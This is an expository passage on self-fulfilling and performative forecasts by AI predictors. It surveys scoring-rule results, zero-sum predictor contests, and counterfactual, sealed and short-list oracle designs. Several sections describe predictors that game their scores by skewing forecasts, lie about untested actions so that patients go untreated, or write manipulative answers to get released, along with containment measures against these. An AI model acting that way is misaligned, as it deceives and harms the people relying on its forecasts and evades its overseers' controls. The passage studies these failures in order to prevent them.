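1. The true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.3d, so the error is d − 0.3d = 0.7d and its square is 0.49d².
2. The unpredictability q(1 − q) becomes (0.6 + 0.3d)(0.4 − 0.3d) = 0.24 − 0.06d − 0.09d².
3. Adding these gives 0.24 − 0.06d + 0.4d². The expected score is 1 minus twice this sum, or 0.52 + 0.12d − 0.8d².
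4. The score stops rising where 0.12 − 1.6d = 0, which is at d = 0.075.

The best-scoring announcement is therefore 67.5%, and the chance of a sell-out after the site makes it is 62.25%.

| Announced | True probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.4800 | 0.5200 |
| 65% | 61.5% | 0.0025 | 0.4736 | 0.5240 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.0055 | 0.4700 | 0.5245 |
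| 70% | 63% | 0.0098 | 0.4662 | 0.5240 |
| 75% | 64.5% | 0.0221 | 0.4580 | 0.5200 |

By exaggerating, the site makes the sell-out a little more certain, and more certain events are easier to score well on. A small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, because the penalty depends on the square of the error, while the gain in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration. Announcing 75% is wrong by more than ten percentage points, yet it scores as well as telling the truth.

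The analyst at the road authority would have to adjust her figure in the opposite direction. Her announcements are self-defeating, so she has to announce less than the honest 60% to push the chance of a jam further from 50%. A bonus for accuracy would therefore give her a reason to make jams more likely. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, her best-scoring announcement is 57.5%, which raises the chance of a jam from 60% to 61.25%.

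A formula from Oesterheld and colleagues covers both examples. Under the quadratic score, at any best-scoring announcement strictly between 0% and 100%,

p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − 0.5).

For the concert, this is 0.3 × 0.175, or 5.25 percentage points. If the response is linear and its slope is above 0.5, the best-scoring announcement is always 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.6 and the same honest figure of 60%, the site would announce a 100% chance of a sell-out, and the true chance would be 84%.

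In the bank-run example, an honest announcement has no error, so its expected score is 1 − 2q(1 − q). That is 0.52 for announcing 60% and 0.82 for announcing either 10% or 90%. Because 10% and 90% tie, the score gives the editor no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

A predictor that may announce anything can do better than either of them. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected score is 0.892. The best low announcement, about 3%, gives an expected score of about 0.844. The scores differ only because the public in this invented example follows extreme pessimism more closely than extreme optimism. A predictor that maximised its score would bring down about 95 of every 100 such banks without wishing to harm them.

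In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes worry that this incentive could lead a much more powerful system to make the world easier to predict. Life is chaotic, they point out, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under a machine's control. A predictor would need enormous influence to bring about such a world through its announcements alone. The danger would be greater if it aimed to maximize its total score over many forecasts, since it could then accept a poor score on one forecast to make later questions easier.

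### Whether a better score would solve the problem

Rewarding every honest forecast equally would remove the predictor's incentive to make the world more predictable, but a strictly proper score can't do this. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that a score is strictly proper exactly when the graph of G curves upwards everywhere and the expected score for announcing p, as the true probability varies, follows the straight line that touches the graph at p. If G were flat, every announcement would earn the same whatever happened, and the predictor would have no reason to be accurate.

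Oesterheld and colleagues use this curvature to show that no strictly proper score always makes honesty best. They first imagine a world where f(p) = p, so every announcement comes true and is honest. Because G is curved, any announcement they start with earns less than some other. They then weaken the public's response very slightly, so that the starting announcement becomes the only fixed point. The scores hardly change, so the other announcement still earns more, although it is now false.

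They also show that honesty is almost never best for smooth reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class. A fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can have the best quadratic score only if it is at exactly 50% or the slope of f is zero there. A small change in the public's response would make either condition fail.

The announcement can be further off when the response to it is stronger. If the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction, the best-scoring announcement under the quadratic score is wrong by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the announcement is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. For a slope of 0.3, these limits are 15 and about 21.4 percentage points. The concert would reach both if its fixed point were 78.6%, because the site would announce 100% and the true probability would be 85%.

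The logarithmic score puts a tighter limit on the error, about 0.22L. That is reassuring for middling probabilities but less so for rare disasters. Suppose the honest figure for a bank failure is 1% and the slope is again 0.3. A predictor maximising its logarithmic score would announce about 0.29%, and the true risk would then be about 0.79%, more than two and a half times as high. Under the quadratic score, it would announce 0%, and the true risk would be 0.7%.

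For events with two outcomes, a designer can choose a score that keeps the error as small as they like if they know how steep the response can be. For any strictly proper score of this type, the error at a best-scoring announcement is the slope of f times G′(p)/G″(p). Oesterheld and colleagues choose an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(kp), for which this ratio is always 1/k. With k = 30, the ticket site would announce 61.4% when the true probability was 60.4%, an error of one percentage point.

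However, this score rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With k = 30, the same small error lowers the expected score about 148 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and more than three million times as much at 75% as at 25%. An employer could hardly offer a forecaster bonuses that varied so much, and an AI system trained on this score might learn very little about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score that limits error this tightly has the same defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

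In the bank-run case, the exponential score also rewards the predictor more for the stable announcement near 90% than for the one near 10%, because G(p) rises with p. The designer can reverse this by scoring the probability that the bank survives instead. This is convenient if everyone wants the bank to survive, but it means the designer is choosing the outcome.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the honest forecast for an election gives three candidates chances of 60%, 20% and 20%. A pollster can misstate how the remaining 40% divides between the two trailing candidates. If voters respond by moving to the leader, the result becomes more predictable, and the pollster's score can rise. For any proper score, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a reaction function that rewards such a misstatement.

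This impossibility result rules out a perfect score, but it doesn't show that every score must perform badly. When the public's response is weak, the error that the proof guarantees is only about 0.013 times the strength of that response.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score to estimate the typical size of the errors. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes and stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best-scoring announcement and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The error was above 0.138 in a quarter of these runs and below 0.042 in another quarter.

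The errors tended to be larger when the public responded more strongly (a correlation of 0.31) and when the honest forecast was further from giving all five outcomes the same probability (0.41).

These are toy models whose reaction functions don't come from data, and real people's responses may not be linear. The simulated predictor also knows exactly how people will respond and always finds the announcement with the highest score. A real predictor that was unsure of its influence would have less to gain from exaggerating, and might not notice the opportunity.

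### Correcting the forecast while holding the outcome fixed

The site announces 67.5% only if it accounts for the announcement's effect on the outcome when it compares scores. If it instead treats the resulting 62.25% chance as given, the best-scoring announcement is 62.25%. Repeating this correction leads to the fixed point at 60%, as it did on the coast road.

Machine-learning researchers call the 67.5% announcement *performatively optimal* because it has the best expected score once its own effect is counted. They call the 60% announcement *performatively stable* because it has the best expected score given the probabilities it produces. For any strictly proper score, the stable announcements are exactly the fixed points.

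Oesterheld and colleagues express the difference as a game between two players. The first chooses an announcement to match the second player's belief about the concert, and the second chooses a belief to match what the announcement will produce. If they choose at the same time, neither can be satisfied unless the announcement is a fixed point. If the first player chooses before the second, it can account for the second player's response and will choose 67.5%.

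Developers can make the corrections without intending to, because they repeat the correction each time they release a forecast, collect the results and train the next version to match them. The forecasts converge to the fixed point from any starting figure as long as the absolute value of the slope of f stays below some fixed number less than 1.

Many AI systems learn by *gradient descent*, which changes a model's internal settings in small steps to improve its score. Suppose the site's model announces 67.5% and the concert sells out. The usual method calculates how a slightly higher announcement would have changed the score, taking the sell-out as given. Averaged over many concerts, these changes move the announcement towards the probability of a sell-out that it produced, and in favourable conditions it settles at a fixed point.

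Learning by trial and error gives a different result. If the model tries many announcements, records the average score that follows each, and repeats the one with the highest average, it will eventually choose 67.5%. Developers can create the same incentive by accident if they compare several training methods on forecasts that people act on and keep the method with the highest total score.

Learning by trial and error may take a long time in the concert example. The two announcements differ by 0.0045 in expected score, and luck changes the score for any one concert by much more. The model would need about 30,000 concerts at each figure before the difference in average score was twice its typical random variation. The bank-run predictor would need only about 340 banks at each figure to learn that announcing 100% scores better than announcing 90%. Trial and error is therefore most worrying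 where a predictor has a lot of influence and makes many similar forecasts.

Another way to hold the outcome fixed is to judge a predictor by its *regret*, the difference between its score and the score of the best alternative forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues take the alternatives from an expert who sees the predictor's announcement and knows the resulting probabilities but not the outcome. They score the expert's forecasts on the outcomes that followed the predictor's announcements. Under some technical conditions, the predictor's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does. The predictor may still switch back and forth between several fixed points. If the comparison used the outcomes that the expert's announcements would have caused, avoiding regret would again require the performatively optimal announcement.

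In a prediction market, the public responds to the average of many traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has in the market. A trader with little money can hardly change the outcome, so she earns most by being accurate. If 100 equal traders with quadratic scores forecast the concert, the market figure in equilibrium is about 60.04%. A single trader with most of the money would face nearly the same temptation as the ticket site. The model does not include traders who have money at stake elsewhere, such as someone who has shorted the bank's shares and would profit from a run.

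None of these methods searches for the most predictable outcome, which is their main advantage over maximising the score directly. But when there are several fixed points, the one they reach doesn't depend on what is best for the public. In the bank-run example it depends on the starting figure, so a programmer who picks that figure without much thought may determine whether the bank survives.

### Whether a predictor has to know about itself

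A predictor can deliberately exploit its influence only if it has some idea that its announcements have effects. AI researcher Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a prediction machine that might begin to make self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that an ordinary learning system wouldn't do so by default.

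Maxwell compares the machine to a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for a prediction that would still be true after they read it. Maxwell argues that a machine built only to find patterns in data has no reason to take this extra step. Its picture of the world might include a box called Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat the box like any other object. He calls such a machine a "dualist", after philosophers who hold that the mind is separate from the physical world.

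The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A model that learned about the box in detail would store the same information twice, once to make predictions and once to describe the box. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and the model would then in effect have identified the box as itself. Maxwell replied that training data usually contain little about the model, so it may never learn such a description. Neither offered an experiment, and which of them is right probably depends on how much a system reads about itself.

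Lukas Finnveden identified a more important difference, in how the machines are trained. If a machine learns only from old records, its answers can't change those records, so training doesn't reward influence. If it makes live forecasts and is scored afterwards, influencing events can raise its score. Finnveden expected a machine that tried things until something worked to end up seeking fixed points. But later results from Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that trial and error on a strictly proper score usually favours announcements that aren't quite fixed points.

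Demski agreed that a machine might make self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. He imagined someone who often asks the machine what he will do, and then tends to do it if he can see how. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts fit his behaviour even better. Together they reach a fixed point without either of them looking for one.

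Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical model of such drift. A machine has to say "A" or "B" each round. When it says "A", A happens 99% of the time, and when it says "B", B always happens. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its answers. It estimates how often A happens and says "A" that often. If it says "A" in half of all rounds, A happens in only 49.5% of them, so the machine lowers its estimate and A becomes rarer still. If it made a new estimate from each large batch of rounds, it would take about 390 batches to go from saying "A" half the time to less than 1% of the time.

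The claim that learning from past outcomes does not favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another holds for a machine that announces probabilities. But a machine that names a single outcome each time can drift towards whichever answer is more reliably self-fulfilling. In Kosoy's model, the machine switches from a forecast that came true 99% of the time to one that always comes true, though it never compares the two.

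Maxwell later conceded much of this. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes several ways a machine with no concept of itself could reach a fixed point. Its operators might keep asking the same question, each time giving it fresh data that include its last answer, until the answer stopped changing. It might also believe that another machine is always right. When it imagines how next year will go, it has to include the other machine's forecast and people's response to it, and it may keep revising the story until the forecast in it comes true. Maxwell admitted in a comment that this revision wouldn't always succeed, but thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point.

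He gave his prize to a commenter called Bunthut. Suppose the machine believes that the box on the desk always picks the self-fulfilling forecast that leads people to make the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully he protects them, which depends on what the box tells him. If he trusts his records less, he will use more paper and need more paperclips, so the machine concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling figure. Since that figure would be correct once given, the machine announces it, which makes its belief about the box true.

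These arguments show that a machine can make self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing about itself, but they don't show how often real systems would do so. Training on historical records can't settle this. Rubi and Johannes point out that a system that ignores the effects of its answers can fit such records as well as one that exploits them, because the records contain no case in which the system's answer changed anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also warns that a system might begin to exploit its influence only after developers deploy it.

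Recent proposals change what the predictor is scored on. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), for example, considers scoring conditional forecasts. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models learn to exaggerate forecasts that people act on. Researchers could test this by training some models on the outcomes of their own forecasts with the usual gradient method, and others by trial and error on the same score. If the theory is right, the models trained by trial and error should skew their announcements to make outcomes more certain, and should do so most when their audience responds most strongly.

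## Telling part of it: conditional, counterfactual and sealed forecasts

A predictor whose announcement would change the outcome can give people less to act on than a full forecast would. It can say what would follow from each action, or what would happen if nobody read its forecast. It can also seal the forecast until the event is over, or pick its answer from a short list. None of these options removes every problem.

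### Conditional forecasts

In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. No single prediction for these patients can be accurate, because a prediction above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% death rate, and any other prediction leads to a 90% death rate.

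The best-scoring figure is exactly 70%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, whereas anything higher would be wrong by at least 50. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore announce 70%, the doctors would withhold the extra care, and 90 of every 100 such patients would die instead of 20.

A conditional forecast, such as "90% will die without extra care and 20% with it," avoids the threshold. The forecast can affect these patients only through the doctors' decision, and each half is conditional on a decision, so both halves are true whatever the doctors do. Even a contrary hearer can't make such a forecast false by what she chooses, because it doesn't predict her choice.

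But a predictor rewarded for accuracy can gain by lying, because the hospital only sees what happens under the treatment it gives. If the predictor honestly says that 20% will die with extra care and 90% without it, the doctors give the care, and the predictor's expected quadratic score is 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68. If it falsely says that 95% will die with extra care, the doctors withhold the care, so that forecast is never tested. The hospital then scores the predictor only on its true forecast that 90% will die without extra care, and its expected score rises to 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.82.

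The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of a good result and the other has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest predictor expects a score of −0.69. If it says the better action has only a 20% chance, the chooser takes the worse one and the predictor expects a higher score of −0.56.

They proved that if a chooser always takes the action that looks best, no *symmetric* score guarantees that a single predictor will lead her to the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without knowing which ones are good.

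One way around the proof is to reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. The hospital could do this easily, since it wants patients to live. But most decisions would require someone to specify in advance how good every outcome is. A predictor rewarded for satisfying customers might also find ways to change what satisfies them.

Another way is to choose at random now and then. Suppose the doctors follow the better-looking forecast 99% of the time and do the opposite 1% of the time, and the hospital divides each score by the probability of the treatment it gave. The expected payment is then

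0.99 × (score for one treatment)/0.99 + 0.01 × (score for the other)/0.01,

which is just the sum of the two scores. The predictor can't gain by steering the choice, so it does best to be honest about both. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated groups of agents with different pieces of information and found that strictly proper scores for decisions let them learn which action to take in which circumstances.

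In the hospital, this honesty would leave 100 of every 10,000 patients without extra care, and about 70 of them would die who would otherwise have lived. The method also requires some chance of taking every action, however terrible. Making that chance tiny reduces the harm, but then an AI system needs an enormous number of training examples for the action to occur even once.

### Setting predictors against each other

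Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards therefore always add up to zero.

Suppose the hospital hires two forecasters, Ada and Ben, who both know the true death rates. If both are honest, each is paid zero. If both lie about extra care and the doctors withhold it, the outcome becomes easier to predict and both raw scores rise from 0.68 to 0.82, but each forecaster is still paid zero. Making the outcome harder to predict also wouldn't help either of them.

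So neither has a motive to steer the doctors, but both might still be lying. To rule this out, Hudson has the chooser follow an *optimistic* rule, which judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone has made for it. Say Ada and Ben both claim that 95% die with extra care. If Ada switches to the true figure of 20%, the doctors believe her and give the care. Her raw score is 0.68 and Ben's is −0.445, so her reward is the difference between them, 1.125.

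They could also lie in the other direction by claiming that only 10% die *without* extra care. Ada can then correct her figure to 90% and be paid 1.28. Her correction doesn't change what the doctors do, because they still rely on Ben's 10%.

The general proof works the same way. A predictor can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying its rival, so in any equilibrium (a set of reports where no predictor could do better by changing only its own) every predictor expects to score exactly zero. But if one predictor made a bad action look better than the best action really is, or made the best action look worse than it is, another could score more than zero by telling the truth. So in every equilibrium, the forecasts for the best action are honest and the chooser takes it.

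The theorem assumes at least two predictors, all of whom know the true probabilities. The chooser can average the forecasts instead of using the optimistic rule, but with three or more predictors this may fail, because one honest forecast may not move the average enough to change the decision. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can achieve the theorem's result only if it is zero-sum. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

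Predictors have less reason to be honest about actions nobody takes. Suppose Ben says everyone dies without extra care, when the true figure is 90%. Under the logarithmic score, his penalty would be unlimited if a single untreated patient survived. Ada could exploit this by claiming that only 19% die without extra care, which would persuade the doctors to withhold it. Ben's lie therefore can't last in equilibrium. Under the quadratic score it can, because his error would lower his score by only 0.02, while Ada's would lower hers by about 1.01.

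A chooser who wants honest forecasts for several actions can randomise among only the actions she finds acceptable if she has more than one predictor. With a single predictor, she would have to include the terrible actions too.

The same kind of contest can also stop a predictor from exaggerating an unconditional forecast. If the ticket site announces 67.5%, a rival who sees this and privately reports the resulting 62.25% will beat the site on average. The site can avoid losing only by announcing the fixed point, 60%. In the bank-run example, however, the contest gives the first predictor no reason to prefer announcing 10% over 90%.

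### Describing the actions finely enough

A conditional forecast avoids influencing the outcome only if the actions it covers include everything the hearer might do in response. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. If the predictor says she won't enjoy her meal, she may order a cheap dish, so the prediction partly determines how the meal turns out.

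The chooser can fix this by listing more detailed actions, but the list quickly becomes huge. She can search it by splitting it in half, asking which half would lead to a better result if she kept searching there, and repeating. With 1,024 possible meals, she needs ten comparisons. She could also ask a predictor which meal the search would end with, then make one comparison between that meal and all the others.

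A conditional forecast works for a diner or a hospital, but not for a crowd. If the road authority broadcasts "the chance of a jam is 30% if we open the extra lane", thousands of drivers hear it and change their plans, and the forecast doesn't account for what they will do. The forecast is best given privately to the official who decides whether to open the lane.

### Experiments and doubts about training

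Hudson tested the contest in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated chooser with random preferences acted on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately used a training method that rewarded the predictors for influencing the choice.

Predictors trained without a contest became the most accurate about whichever action the chooser took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the chooser stopped getting better results. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the chooser from taking it. With the zero-sum contest, accuracy improved both for the chosen action and across all eight,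 and the chooser's results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant.

In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the chooser. Pitting a predictor against an identical copy of itself reduced the manipulation about as well as removing its influence from the training signal. When the copy was slightly different, the manipulation fell faster and further than it did with the influence removed.

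These results are encouraging, but they don't test the main theorem very directly. The simulated chooser usually picked actions that looked good but gave every action some chance of being chosen, so even a lie about a bad action could be caught. Hudson also ran a version where only actions with above-median expected value could be chosen and found no major change, which partly answers this worry. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a large model making forecasts about the real world.

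The most serious doubt is about the assumption that all the predictors know the same things. Suppose Ben knows nothing and says 50% for everything, and the doctors average his forecasts with Ada's. His quadratic score is always 0.5, so subtracting it from Ada's leaves her incentive to lie unchanged. If she is honest, the doctors give extra care and her net score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If she says that 95% die with extra care, the averages are 72.5% with it and 70% without, so the doctors withhold it and her net score is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

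Hudson looked for a score that would work when predictors have private information and now doubts that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the chosen action reveals something about the other predictors' reports. A predictor therefore does best to forecast what will happen *given that the chooser picks the action*, which may differ from what the action would cause.

Two copies of one model would know the same things, but their incentives depend on which decision theory they follow. A copy that follows causal decision theory treats the other's report as fixed and tries to beat it. A copy that follows evidential decision theory expects the other's report to match its own, so it expects a reward of zero whatever it reports and has no reason to be honest.

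The contest may also fail in practice. Language models learn mostly from existing text, which their predictions can't affect, so developers would have to add the contest after this training or mix in invented decision problems. A model might then learn to be honest only in problems that look invented. Even if training worked, the contest would remove only the motives that come from the score. If a predictor could also act in the world, competition might make things worse. For example, if its rivals all expected Bob to win an election, it could outscore them by forecasting a win for Alice and bribing Bob to drop out.

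### Counterfactual forecasts

For the coast road, the counterfactual forecast is the 80% in the analyst's notebook. The figure is easy to define, but a predictor needs a reason to report it, and ordinary rewards depend on what happens after people hear the announcement.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a reward for an AI system that depends only on the cases where nobody reads its answer. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would manipulate its readers into releasing the system, and that release would earn the system the highest possible reward. Their procedure has four steps.

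1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The system answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so only rarely.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

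If F is the quantity, o the answer and S the scoring rule, the reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 when the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The system gains nothing from writing a manipulative message, since it gets no reward when somebody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram, in which no arrow leads from the world where people read the answer to the system's reward.

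Armstrong devised a simple game that shows how this differs from other designs. Each round, a system announces a number x between −5 and 5, and its penalty is the squared difference between x and the number that then occurs. That number varies at random around an average that depends on x. The average equals the announced number at −2 and at 4, so both are fixed points, but the outcome varies much more after an announcement of 4. The system can also corrupt the scoring and get a perfect result by announcing almost exactly 2.5.

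| How the system chooses its number | What it ends up announcing | Average squared error when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes and ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 numbers and keeps the best | 2.5, the trick | 0 |
| Counterfactual: learns only from hidden rounds | 1 | 2 |

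In the counterfactual version, the device hides the answer in a tenth of all rounds and publishes a zero instead. The outcomes in those rounds average 1, so the system learns to announce 1 and gains nothing from the trick. But when people read "1", the outcomes average 2, so the forecast is accurate only for the rounds in which the device hides it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. A prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate even if people read it, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5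 = 10.5.

An investor who took the 6 at face value would be misled. If she knew how the market responds to the announcement, she could multiply the 6 by 1.3 and get the right answer, but she would have to work out that response herself, which is often the hardest part of the forecast.

For warnings, though, the gap between a counterfactual forecast and what actually happens is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants to act on the prediction and make it false. If a system predicts that a dam will burst and engineers repair it in time, an ordinary score would penalize the system for being wrong, while a counterfactual score would reward it for describing what happens when nobody gets the warning.

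The design has other drawbacks. People can't act on a hidden answer, so a hidden warning about the dam would save nobody. If the device hides 1% of answers to a weekly question, the system gets feedback about once every two years. Somebody also has to observe the outcome when the answer is hidden. The answer to "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they never see the forecast.

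*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides the answers only inside the system's own planning model. People then get every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

Asking a second system whenever the device hides the first one's answer would defeat the purpose of hiding it, because the first system could anticipate this and predict what happens after people read the second answer. The same problem can arise by accident when several organisations run their own counterfactual systems. Suppose ten newspapers each hide a tenth of their forecasts about a bank, using separate random devices. When one newspaper hides its figure, the chance that the other nine have all done so too is one in a billion. Its system therefore learns to predict how depositors respond to the other newspapers. If all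 ten use copies of the same system, they will tend towards a figure that comes true when nine newspapers print it, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling again. To prevent this, all ten would have to hide their figures at the same time.

Even with a single system, the design removes only the system's motive to influence people, and its forecasts can still affect what they do. If the bank would have a 70% chance of a run without any forecast, the system reports 70%, and depositors who read that figure may panic and withdraw their money.

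### Sealed forecasts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, accepts that Alice may be unable to tell Bob what he is about to do without making her prediction false. He gives this little weight because she can easily prove afterwards that she knew. She can put the prediction in an envelope that Bob opens once he has acted. Or she can send him a *cryptographic commitment*, in effect a scrambled copy of the prediction, and give him the key later. A sound scheme prevents Bob from unscrambling the message early and Alice from producing a different key that turns it into a different prediction.

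Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, Bob's view of himself would probably change as radically as if he had known the predictions in advance. That seems plausible, but the effect depends on how accurate she is. Aaronson once wrote a program that invited people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked and guessed each key from the patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time. Random guessing would do that well over 100 presses only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the program was clearly detecting real patterns. Yet hardly anyone would conclude from it that they lack free will. Aaronson suggests that people would find 99% accuracy threatening, but not 51%.

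Sealing a forecast is more useful for checking the predictor than for unsettling the people it describes. Nobody can react to the contents, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, and a correct forecast can't have come true because it was announced. A city could test a new traffic system by sealing its forecasts for a year before letting it broadcast any. Sealing would also suit the bank regulator's list of accurate figures.

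A single correct sealed prediction proves very little. If Alice seals one prediction that Bob will order the fish and another that he will order the pasta, she can open whichever turns out to be right. Bob should insist that she seal only one prediction before each choice and show him all of them afterwards, including the wrong ones.

A sealed forecast can't guide anyone's action, because it stays sealed until the hearer can no longer use it. Giving Bob the key in time to change his order is the same as telling him the forecast. Sealing also doesn't guarantee that his behaviour stays the same, because just knowing that an AI had made a prediction changed what Naito and Shirado's participants chose.

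### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth* oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people have checked in advance, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of ten companies. This is meant to stop the system from composing a message that persuades its readers to release it. In Armstrong's game, the system with 11 options never found the trick at 2.5, while the one with 101 options did.

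The reward has to depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise the system could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. Two systems could do the same together. Suppose five bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the full answer takes ten bits. Asking one system for the first five bits and another for the last five is safe only if someone can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

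Because people always read the answer, they can reward the system for advice that would otherwise be hard to score. For example, they can ask it to choose the most promising research project from a list, fund both that project and one picked at random, and reward the system according to how much better its choice did.

But even a one-bit answer can have a large effect. Answering "yes" to "Will there be a run on this bank?" may be enough to cause one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

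### Which form suits which hearer

| Form | Hearer it suits | Purpose it suits | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | One person or body that will make a decision and can list its options | Choosing between actions | The predictor can gain by steering the choice, or a crowd will also hear the forecast |
| Counterfactual forecast | People who can prevent a harm, or who know how much their own response will change things | Warnings, and estimates of what would happen without a forecast | Hearers will take the figure as a prediction of what will actually happen |
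| Sealed forecast | An auditor, or the person the forecast is about once she has acted | Proving what a predictor knew, and testing it before anyone relies on it | Somebody needs the information in time to act |
| Answer from a short list | People who don't trust the system to write freely | Picking from options they have already checked | Naming an answer could make it come true |

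## When to speak and when to stay silent

Before choosing among these forms, a predictor has to decide whether to tell people anything. A warning can help people prevent a disaster that the predictor has forecast, but not one that it foreknows will happen. This difference complicates even the case that seems easiest to decide, in which a warning about a disaster could save lives.

### Warnings that can't prevent anything

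Suppose an oracle that is never wrong foresees that a woman will die in a train accident. The oracle can't use this foreknowledge to save her. If it warned her and she lived by staying off trains, her death in the accident would never have happened, so the oracle couldn't have foreseen it.

This doesn't make the woman powerless, since she may be able to stay off trains. But if the oracle has foreseen her death on one, then for some reason she boards it despite the warning. In *Foreknowledge, fate and freedom*, Rennick (2015) argues that foreknowledge is puzzling but possible, that it needn't lead to fatalism or take away free will, and that philosophers can resolve its paradoxes in the same way as those of time travel. The time traveller fails to kill his grandfather for some ordinary reason, and the woman could likewise fail to avoid trains because, for example, she doubts the oracle or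 forgets what it told her.

Sayan and Çağatay (2019), in *Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future*, accept that this could happen occasionally, but not that it could happen to everyone. They imagine a machine in Central Park that truthfully answers any question about the future. People who ask how they will die never hear "in a train accident" or "from a poisonous mushroom", because they would avoid trains or mushrooms and prove the machine wrong. They therefore die only of incurable diseases, great catastrophes and old age, while people who never ask still die of avoidable causes. The machine can tell a man that a building will crush him in an earthquake, but not where and when, because he would then stay away. Its regular users soon have hardly any accidents, bad investments or unhappy marriages.

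Sayan and Çağatay ask why the machine's customers would avoid accidents when it only sees and reports, and never gives warnings that would explain this. If strange mishaps instead made every prophecy come true, that run of mishaps would be just as hard to explain. They conclude that no such machine can exist.

Their argument is persuasive against a machine that answers every question in full. But they allow the machine to give no answer to a customer who plans to eat the pear if it predicts the apple, and vice versa. They suggest that its screen might go black or a fuse might blow. If the screen can go black for him, it can also go black for the woman who would avoid trains. She may then die in an accident that the machine predicted but couldn't tell her about, so its customers needn't live unusually long. The foreknowledge Rennick defends is therefore still possible, provided its owner often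 keeps quiet.

Telling people only good news doesn't fully solve the problem. A contrary man who hears that he will win the lottery may refuse to buy a ticket. One person may also welcome an event that somebody else would prevent. If a merger will double the value of a man's shares and cost his neighbour her job, the machine can tell him only if the news won't reach anyone who could stop the merger.

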